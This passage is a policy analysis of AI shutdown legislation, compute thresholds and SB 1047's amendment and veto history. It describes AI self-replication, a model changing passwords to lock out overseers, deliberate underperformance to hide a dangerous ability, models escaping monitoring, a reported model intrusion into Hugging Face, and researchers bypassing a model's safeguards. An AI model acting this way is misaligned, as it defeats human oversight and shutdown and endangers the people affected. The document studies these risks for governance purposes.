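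The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Without this exclusion, companies would have to report a covered incident each time they deliberately provoked a model into misbehaving. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

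An order would take effect even if the company objected. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. It would also have to preserve the model's weights, which would help investigators but leave a copy that could be stolen or restarted. The weak point is the reporting deadline. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and by then a model that copied itself on the first day could be on many servers.

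Companies that broke the rules would face fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that only just met the revenue minimum would earn about $1.4 million a day from its model, so defying an order would cost it more than it earned. A company that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day and could afford to resist for some time. The government could then ask a court to enforce the order.

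In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### Objections to shutdown rules

Open-source developers can object that they could never publish a model's weights if the law made them responsible for shutting down every copy. SB 1047 addressed this by limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control. The Lieu–Moran bill has no such explicit limit. A company that sold access to a model and also published its weights would have to be able to "shut down such technology", but could stop only the copies on its own servers. The department must consider how companies make weights available when it updates the definitions, so it could write an exception.

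Such an exception would leave a gap, because publishing a model would free its developer from having to stop other people's copies. Lieu argues for acting quickly because the "advanced closed-weight models are already doing" unauthorized hacks of other companies, as he said in an interview reported in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). That is a good reason to start with closed models, but it doesn't remove the danger from open ones. SB 1047 addressed that danger by prohibiting releases that posed an unreasonable risk, and the Lieu–Moran bill has no equivalent provision.

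Others doubt that a switch would work when most needed. In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen imagine an AI that attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. They regard such scenarios as science fiction and a poor basis for policy. A switch that depended on those passwords would fail, but one held by the company that owned the machines might still work, which is an argument for SB 1047's duty on cluster operators. The Lieu–Moran bill has no separate duty for companies that only rent out computing power.

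Supporters reply that without a law, nobody can be sure that even the ordinary cases are covered. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI as saying that "no law guarantees" that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. This seems right for the ordinary cases. A switch that fails against a very capable, hostile model may still stop a less capable one, and most failures will probably involve less capable models.

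People also disagree about who should decide. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) calls it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The Lieu–Moran bill is fairly clear on the first two points. The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the bill lists the available measures. It is less clear about when those measures would be justified, because "a goal that is not a goal intended" could describe much of what models do wrong.

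In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find security flaws. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, as Roll Call reports. The department lifted the controls later that month. The suspension shows that a developer can take a hosted model offline, at least when the model isn't resisting. Because uninvolved customers also lost access, it also shows why officials need more precise tools.

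Lieu and Moran's bill tells the department to consider requiring responses such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. These options would make a stop less damaging only if customers had prepared for it. A hospital that had replaced its scheduling software with a model, and kept neither the old software nor the staff who knew how to run it, would have no system to fall back on.

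## Compute, cost and revenue thresholds

Most of the duties and powers described so far apply only to models and companies above a certain size. Lawmakers measure size by the computation used to train a model, the cost of that computation, or the developer's yearly revenue. A developer may have few or no duties for a model below these thresholds, even if the model can do everything a law's definition of catastrophe describes.

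### Estimating training computation

The laws count training computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model uses each of its parameters, or weights, in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each one. This gives a rule of thumb:

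training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 1.02 × 10^26. That is just above the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on the same text takes about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU's threshold.

The formula includes only the parameters that a model uses for each token, which in many recent models are a small fraction of the total. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has one trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion per token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold.

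A company can also estimate training compute from its hardware. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would together reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Because the company has to book the chips before training starts, it usually knows in advance whether a model will cross the threshold.

### The American thresholds

SB 1047 covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, according to the final text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). If the chips in the example rented for $2 an hour, the 29-day run would cost about $139 million and the bill would apply. At $1 an hour, the same run would produce an equally capable model for about $69 million, and the bill would not apply. The bill would therefore have covered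 fewer models of a given size as chips became cheaper, and the $100 million threshold would also have risen with inflation.

SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and spent more than $10 million doing so, would have become the developer of a new covered model. An earlier version, described in a 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, had no $10 million minimum.

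Under the final wording, a copy with less fine-tuning than that counted as a derivative of the original model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes a copy that somebody altered for $50,000, even though that can be enough to remove a model's refusals to help with weapons. A prosecutor could still have argued that the original model "materially enabled" the harm.

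SB 53 keeps the 10^26 threshold but drops the cost test. Its text, which AGORA reproduces, counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Any company that trains a model above the threshold must publish a short transparency report and report critical safety incidents. Only companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a safety plan and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

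In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue threshold to the bill to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September, legislators had raised it to $500 million and removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill. The committee's later analysis lists both changes among those that addressed opponents' concerns.

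Revenue shows whether a company can afford the paperwork, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's models are. Suppose a laboratory has $5 billion from investors, sells almost nothing, and trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations for its own research. SB 53 wouldn't require it to publish a plan for managing that model, even though a model used only internally could escape its developer's control.

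SB 53 may also have a gap when two companies train the same model. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and neither company has done so alone. The state could argue that the second company's total includes the original run. But under that reading, a startup that made small changes to a very large open-weight model would also become a frontier developer.

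The first version of New York's RAISE Act resembled SB 1047. The State Senate's text applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. That cost included only the final training run, not failed runs or early experiments, which can be expensive.

The act also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs to give it similar abilities. A distilled model counted if its computation cost more than $5 million. The duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so the clause mainly covered smaller versions that the largest developers made of their own models. A startup that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have had no duties, even though the clause seems aimed at cheap copies.

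The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) removed the distillation clause and the cost test and adopted California's compute and revenue thresholds. Illinois uses the same thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | Training computation | Cost or revenue | Modified or distilled models | Who can change the compute line |
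|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | More than 10^26 | Computing cost above $100 million | Separate line for fine-tuning: 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | State agency, by yearly regulation from 2027 |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26, including later training | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | No separate line | Legislature, after yearly recommendations from 2027 |
| RAISE Act, first version | More than 10^26 | Computing cost above $100 million | Distilled models costing more than $5 million | Legislature, with no scheduled review |
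| RAISE Act, amended version | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | No separate line | Legislature, after yearly reports from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | No separate line | Legislature, after yearly reports from 2029 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, as a presumption | None | Guidelines set a line at one third of the original computation | European Commission |

### Europe's rebuttable presumption

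The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of California's and, unlike California's, creates a rebuttable presumption. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. To rebut the presumption, the provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument.

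The Commission can also place a model below the line in the category, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used for training, or signs of it such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
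- results on tests of ability, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, presumed to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

A company can predict the result of the compute test fairly easily, but not how officials will weigh the other criteria. Those criteria allow the Commission to deal with a small model that turns out to be dangerous, which no agency in California, New York or Illinois has the power to do.

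Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, the total includes computation used to generate artificial training data as well as computation used for training itself. A company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, that means more than 10^26. SB 1047's fixed threshold for modified models would have been less than a third of that.

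### What a compute line assumes

A compute threshold implies that dangerous abilities appear first in the largest training runs, which only a few rich companies can afford. If this is right, officials can watch a handful of developers and learn of a new danger before it spreads. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature says that legislation should keep up with the frontier and alert the public to serious risks from "the very most advanced" systems, without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

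The assumption is weaker in three other cases. A specialised model may need little computation to become dangerous in one field, which was part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047. A company may distil a frontier model's abilities into a small model. A later developer may reach the same abilities with better methods and fewer chips.

These cases weaken the assumption more for misuse than for loss of control. An older or smaller model may be good enough to help a terrorist grow a pathogen. A model that evades a well-equipped developer's monitoring probably has to be close to the best in the world, at least at first. Later, as more people run models of that ability with less monitoring, smaller ones may escape control as well.

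### How many models and companies cross the lines

Companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so outsiders must estimate it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations. In *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, a United States Studies Centre explainer, Shen and Lim put the number of models covered by SB 53 at three, from developers including OpenAI and xAI.

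Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that SB 53 covered about five to eight companies. It also placed the compute threshold several orders of magnitude above any existing training run, which conflicts with the other counts. The number of companies covered can exceed the number of known models above the threshold, because the law covers a developer once it starts a training run intended to exceed it.

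The number of models above 10^26 is likely to grow quickly. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (July 2026) counted only a handful, but cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then, a model just above the threshold may be quite ordinary.

Europe's lower threshold reached that point sooner. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put the count at more than 30 in May, attributing the figure to the research group Epoch AI. That figure is second-hand, but it fits Bertuzzi's report.

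### Cheaper abilities and computation after training

The computation needed for a given ability falls as developers improve their methods. Epoch AI researchers estimated that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, an ability that first required 10^26 operations, the American threshold, would require only 10^25, the European threshold, after about 27 months, and less after that.

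DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, shows how far below the thresholds a capable model can be. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests, four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. DeepSeek built R1 on a base model that uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training the base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek estimated that this training cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

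DeepSeek also published R1's weights. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. If a dangerous ability followed the same pattern, officials would have about three months from when it first appeared at a large company to when it became generally available. California reviews its definitions only once a year.

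This evidence concerns general ability, and weapons knowledge could spread faster or slower. For example, developers can leave dangerous biology out of the training data, and a model that catches up in mathematics may still be poor at laboratory work. R1's success shows that training computation is a poor guide to ability when models come from different years, but it doesn't show that a model of R1's size could help someone build a weapon.

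Developers also now use a larger share of their computation after a model's initial training. xAI said in July 2025 that Grok 4's reinforcement learning was on the same scale as its initial training. The rule of thumb would miss about half of such a model's computation if applied only to the initial training text. SB 53 counts all of it, so its threshold is harder to avoid than one based on initial training alone.

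None of these laws' compute thresholds count the computation used to run a model after deployment. A user can often get better results by letting a model reason for longer or by running many copies at once. A criminal who spends $1 million running a model just below the threshold may find a software flaw that they would have missed with $20, but the model's training computation doesn't change, so it stays below the threshold.

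### Why lawmakers still use compute

The main argument for a compute threshold is that a company can apply it before training a model, which is when SB 1047's duties began. A test of dangerous ability requires an existing model, and its results can be disputed because a model may score badly until somebody finds a better way to prompt it.

Size limits also spare most companies. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page by the bill's supporters, argued that the vast majority of AI startups would have few or no new duties because their models cost far less than $100 million. This is a stronger argument for exempting small companies from expensive duties, such as yearly audits, than from reporting serious incidents, which costs them very little.

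Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers should look for danger first, but a much worse way to tell which models are safe, especially as older abilities come to require less compute. The EU presumes that models above a compute threshold pose systemic risk, and it can also designate smaller models. This handles the problem better than the American laws do, provided that the AI Office has the staff to find those smaller models.

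### Moving the line

Critics who call a threshold outdated may want it raised or lowered. France and Germany pushed to raise the European threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code's safety chapter, also supported a revision. But if 10^25 operations produce a more capable model each year, a higher threshold would exempt models more capable than those the law originally covered.

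One argument for raising the 10^25 FLOP threshold is that legislators based it on 2023 technology, and models trained with that much compute have since become common without causing a catastrophe. Another is that officials with a small staff may do more good by examining the ten most capable models closely than by reading reports on fifty. But a model's ability to help a terrorist doesn't decline when competitors overtake it, which is a reason to keep the threshold where it is.

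The Commission can change the European threshold without reopening the whole AI Act, by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, while work on the criteria for systemic risk was put off. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update by April, and Crowell & Moring still gave the threshold as 10^25 in July.

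SB 1047 would have given a Californian agency similar power. From 2027, the agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year by regulation, with the approval of a nine-member board. Inside Global Tech notes that it could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold. If computing prices had fallen far enough for a capable model to cost $60 million to train, the law would not have covered that model even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations.

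An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. Legislators replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, although Shen and Lim describe it as if it were still in the law. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the yearly review as a response to "scope creep", in which a fixed threshold gradually covers more developers than lawmakers intended. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed which companies to cover among the design decisions California faces.

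The two Californian texts give their reviewers different aims. SB 1047's agency had to ensure that the threshold covered models posing a significant risk of critical harm, and had to consider how much computation had gone into models already identified as dangerous. SB 53's reviewers must ensure that the definition covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If a model trained with 10^26 operations could still help someone build a weapon in 2030, but hundreds of others were equally capable, SB 1047's agency would have had a reason to keep covering it, while SB 53's reviewers would have a reason to recommend that the law stop covering it.

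The federal government's voluntary rules are even more flexible. A recent executive order from the Trump administration sets no numerical threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count, according to Crowell & Moring. The director can respond to a small but dangerous model without waiting for Congress, but a company can't tell from the order whether its next model will be covered.

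## How SB 1047 was amended and vetoed

SB 1047 changed a great deal between February and August 2024, but its list of catastrophes changed much less than the duties attached to that list. The bill, officially the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), went through ten rounds of amendment before the final votes. Companies asked for many of these changes. Most of their requests concerned when the state could step in, and few concerned which disasters should count.

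### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

Wiener's first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined the danger by what a model could do. A "hazardous capability" was the capability "to be used to enable" one of four harms, early versions of the four categories in the final bill. This version defined "critical harm" by referring to that list.

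The words "to be used" suggest a person using the model as a tool, but the February text also barred developers from beginning training if there was an unreasonable risk that "an individual, or the covered model itself" could cause a critical harm. This is a plainer reference to loss of control than anything in the final definition. The matching ban on release mentioned only an individual, which implies that a model might cause such harm by itself before release, but that only people would cause it afterward.

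In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) dropped "hazardous capability" and rewrote the bill around the risk of "causing or enabling a critical harm". The committee said it wanted to simplify circular definitions, but the new wording also extended the release ban to cover a model's own conduct as well as misuse, because a model can "cause" a harm without a person using it. The committee's summary of the bill no longer included the ban on starting dangerous training runs, and that ban never returned. Anthropic's letters on the bill came later, so they can't explain its removal.

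The committee also removed a condition that the harm be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. It gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. Under the old wording, the robot might not have counted, because its maker could have stabbed people just as easily without it. According to the committee, Wiener and the sponsors had meant the condition only to excuse models for repeating information that people could find elsewhere. The new wording therefore excluded only public information, which brought more autonomous violence within the definition.

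Another June change began with a complaint from the California Chamber of Commerce. The February bill required developers to decide before training whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities. In April the California Legislature made this step optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". The chamber called it a catch-22, since a developer has to train a model to test it. That was partly an exaggeration, because a developer without the exemption could still train a model if it took the required precautions. The committee accepted the point about testing and abolished the exemption. This made the bill stricter, since every covered developer now had to take the precautions.

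### Autonomous crimes

Legislators rewrote the item on autonomous crimes more often than any other part of the definition. In February it covered a model that "autonomously engages" in conduct that would violate the Penal Code if a human did it. In June the committee narrowed this to serious or violent felonies, which fits murder and arson better than fraud. The committee also added mass casualties as an alternative to financial damage, so a model that killed many people but destroyed little property would now count.

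By the end of August, amendments had replaced the word "autonomously" with a test of limited human oversight and removed the restriction to serious or violent felonies. A court can more easily check who was supervising a model than decide whether the model was acting on its own. The new test also covered more cases, including a fraud that a user starts and then leaves the model to carry out.

The cyberattack item also became narrower that summer. The June text covered harm "resulting from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure", however the model contributed. The final text required the model to conduct the attack or give precise instructions for it, so general advice to a hacker no longer counted. Anthropic didn't ask for this change or the new test of oversight in either of its letters. The sponsors' summary of the August amendments doesn't mention either change, so it is unclear who wanted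 them.

### Anthropic's letters and the August amendments

In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. The company accepted the bill's threat model, naming large-scale misuse, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and "the potential for AI systems to act autonomously in destructive ways". It objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, in which the state could seek large penalties from a company whose precautions fell short even if nobody had been hurt.

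Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Companies would write and publish their own safety plans, and the state would mostly just check that they had done so honestly. A company whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share liability for it. Anthropic argued that safety research was too young for officials to know which precautions worked, and that liability would give companies a strong incentive to find out.

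This argument is fairly strong for disasters that a company can survive and pay for, but weaker for the largest ones. A company worth $50 billion has no more to lose from a pandemic that costs $2 trillion than from an accident that costs $50 billion, because either would bankrupt it. Anthropic's proposal partly allowed for this by letting the state act early against "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety".

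Wiener announced amendments on 15 August. Calvin described them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He credited conversations with industry, academic and open-source "stakeholders", but did not name Anthropic. On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the new text was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024).

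| Change or request | Who asked for it | Outcome | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator | Anthropic, among others | Adopted, but an existing agency took over some of its powers | Strong; the sponsors cite complaints about overhead |
| Replace "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" | Anthropic criticised the old standard and proposed factors for judging care | Adopted | Inferred from the wording and timing |
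| Limit penalties before harm | Anthropic | Adopted for fines, but not for injunctions | Strong; the sponsors cite fears of premature enforcement |
| Remove criminal perjury and uniform pricing rules | Anthropic, among others | Adopted | Strong for pricing; inferred for perjury |
| Remove the open category of comparable harms | Anthropic | Refused | Direct request |
| Exclude military and intelligence operations from critical harm | Anthropic | Refused | Direct request |
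| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents | Anthropic | Refused | Direct request |

The Frontier Model Division would have issued safety standards, reviewed companies' certifications and advised the attorney general on violations. Anthropic feared that the division would have a broad, vague mandate and no experience of building frontier models. Under the amended bill, the Government Operations Agency would have issued safety guidance and binding rules for auditors, and updated the computing threshold. Anthropic still worried that auditors would end up judging, before anything went wrong, whether a company had taken reasonable care.

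The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" moved the test from the result to the developer's effort. Suppose a developer runs every known test, but the model hides a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly, then uses it to kill people after release. Under the old standard, one could argue that the developer's safety plan had never provided the assurance the law required. Under the new one, the developer would have complied if it had tested as carefully as a reasonable person would. Calvin explained the change by noting that models can behave in unexpected ways. The change helps developers most when that happens, as it does in many loss-of-control scenarios.

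The August amendments ended only some enforcement before harm, though they have been described as ending all of it. The February version allowed court orders, such as an order to delete a model, only in cases of harm or an imminent threat, but put no such limit on fines. The final text limited fines instead of injunctions. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) confirms that a court could still have required a developer to fix a serious flaw before continuing to sell a model. Anthropic called this remaining power a possible "vector for overreach".

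Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing to develop a model, then skips the biological tests it promised in its safety protocol, and nobody is hurt. Under the February text, it could have faced a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation. Under the final text, it would probably have faced no fine, but a court could have ordered it to run the tests. A fine would have become possible if the violation later led to one person's injury, because the harm didn't have to be a critical harm.

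### What the lobbying changed

On the available record, lobbying changed when the law would act far more than it changed the catastrophe the law described. Anthropic directly asked legislators twice to change the definition of critical harm, and they refused both times. Its successful requests concerned regulators, standards of proof and penalties. The clearest changes to the catastrophe scenario came from the Assembly committee, which gave its own reasons for them. Some doubt remains about lobbying's influence because a company could have privately requested the unexplained summer edits.

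By August, the state could no longer fine a company simply because it had prepared badly for a model escape that hadn't happened yet. This later timing suits some threat models better than others. Acting after the first injury may be early enough when criminals misuse a chatbot, because the developer can block the method before more people copy it. It may be much too late when a model has already spread beyond its developer's servers. The final bill kept some early protection, including the requirement that developers have a shutdown capability in place before training.

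In July, Anthropic had warned about models acting autonomously. Its August letter did not repeat that warning, and predicted serious misuse in cybersecurity and biology within perhaps one to three years. Amodei judged that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but added that the company was not certain. A year later, when it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" SB 1047.

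### Who supported and opposed the bill

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) also recorded support from tech companies and labor organizations. The Senate then passed the bill 32 to 1. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, backed it, as did Elon Musk, the founder of xAI.

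Most of the large companies did not support the bill. OpenAI argued in August that the federal government should handle such risks, and Google called some of the requirements technically unfeasible. In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, warned that the bill would endanger open-source models, "rely on standards that do not exist" and fragment regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the US lead in AI. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li among the critics.

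Eight of California's representatives in Congress wrote to Newsom in August, a rare intervention in a state bill. They called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news outlet Mission Local. Zoe Lofgren, one of the eight, had already explained her objections in a letter to Wiener as the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2024). She supported the bill's whistleblower protections and public computing plan, but wanted legislators to set the rest aside for further study.

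Opponents' letters often combined objections that rest on different views of the danger. For example, someone who thinks the scenarios are imaginary has no reason to want Congress to deal with them.

#### Are the scenarios hypothetical?

Lofgren argued that researchers had no standardized way to test whether a model could cause a critical harm, so a legal duty that relied on such tests would impose costs without making anyone safer. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models led to mass casualties. She also objected that the bill largely ignored discrimination and misinformation, which were already hurting people.

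Supporters could accept much of this. The Assembly committee thought it "possible, but unlikely" that the model behind ChatGPT could cause a critical harm, and it said the bill's threshold was roughly ten times the computing power of any existing model. The main disagreement was over whether to regulate models that did not yet exist. The committee quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which warned that waiting for concrete harms would almost certainly mean regulating too late. In a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Wiener said that developers would have to look for "not a remote or theoretical risk, but a concrete risk".

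Lofgren was right about the tests, and Anthropic made a similar point when it compared safety plans to wet clay. This was a good reason to avoid rigid testing rules, as the August amendments partly did, but a weaker reason to impose no duty at all, since reasonable care doesn't require a company to run a test that nobody has invented. Her description of the risks as "existential" also fitted the committee's rhetoric better than the bill, whose threshold of $500 million in damage is far short of human extinction.

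#### Should Congress deal with them?

National security is mainly a federal responsibility, and federal agencies hold the secret information needed to judge whether a model helps with a nuclear or biological weapon. A state agency might misjudge the danger, and different states might make different mistakes. This objection assumes that catastrophe is a serious concern, especially through weapons misuse. It applies less well to loss of control, because a state has an ordinary interest in what a company's software does within its borders.

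Anthropic agreed in principle but expected Congress to act too slowly. It suggested that California could draw on federal expertise, for example by using guidance from the AI Safety Institute. The final bill referred developers to such guidance and would not have applied where federal law overrode it. The objection would have been much stronger if Congress had been close to passing a law, but it still hasn't passed one more than two years later.

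#### Should users be liable instead?

The California Chamber of Commerce wanted liability to rest with "the user who intended to do harm", because a developer can't foresee or block every use of its model. This argument is strongest for open models, since a company that publishes a model can't monitor how people use it. Lofgren predicted that companies facing liability would stop publishing their models. Smaller firms that build on free models would then lose access to them.

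Anthropic answered with the example of a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. Courts rightly don't blame the laptop's manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent the attack. But an AI developer can train its model to refuse, so it has a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. Relying on the user's liability is also impractical, because an attacker who expects to die won't be deterred by a lawsuit, and his estate couldn't compensate the victims.

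The August amendments addressed part of the chamber's concern by excluding harm that a criminal could have caused as easily without the developer's model. But the objection fails in cases of loss of control. When a model acts against everyone's wishes, no user intended the harm, so placing all liability on malicious users would leave nobody responsible.

### Newsom's veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it sorted models by cost and computing power instead of the actual risks they posed. He did not adopt any of the objections above in full. He agreed that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe consequences, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve or no role for California in matters of national security.

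Newsom argued that by covering only the largest models, the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", a phrase quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. As Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports, he wanted the law to consider whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

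A law built around those tests would catch many accidents and unfair decisions. A model that sets drug doses in a hospital, for example, meets all of them. But a general chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen might meet none, because home use isn't a high-risk deployment. A model that escapes during training might also meet none, because nobody has deployed it yet. Newsom accepted that a catastrophe was possible, but the approach he recommended would have missed the main catastrophes in the bill.

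Newsom's criticism of size limits was stronger, since a small model can be dangerous in one field, but it was a better argument for extending the bill to such models than for having no law. Wiener made a similar complaint in a statement published by the California State Senate, saying that by Newsom's account the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Wiener also called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill's main effect would have been to make companies adopt safety protocols, which is what Newsom said he wanted.

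Newsom also asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis", a study of how AI abilities and risks were developing, and recruited Li and other experts to produce it. This was a reasonable request, but the study couldn't settle the dispute by itself. It could show that models were getting better at biology, but a governor who wanted evidence of how many people a future attack would kill would have to wait until the attack happened.

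It is hard to tell how much the lobbying influenced Newsom. Mission Local writes that he "listened" to the members of Congress, but his veto message rejected their view that the danger was merely hypothetical. The message was also a public justification, so it may leave out the reasons that mattered most.

### Looking back in September 2026

Two years later, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Mission Local asked the people involved whether the veto had been a mistake. Wiener said that critics had dismissed the risks as science fiction and that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, also called the veto a mistake. Calvin, by then at the policy group Encode AI, said that SB 1047 would have let the state start work on mandatory audits and required companies to do more to guard against loss of control. The yearly audits would have begun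 in January 2026, about six months before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion.

Wiener also believed that SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. This is plausible for the bill's reporting rule, which applied when a model's autonomous behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The intrusion itself was much less clearly a critical harm, which required mass casualties or very large losses. Nobody can know whether an audit would have found the weakness in time. The incident weakens the claim that models acting outside their developers' control are science fiction, but it provides little evidence about whether such models will cause mass deaths.

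Newsom's office replied that he had since signed SB 53, which was meant to change as threats evolved. Lofgren and Ro Khanna, another of the eight representatives, said they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna still preferred federal regulation and proposed an AI Safety Institute with power over reinforcement learning, the training method he blamed for the incident. Most of the other signatories declined to comment or did not respond.

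## How SB 53 and the New York law were narrowed

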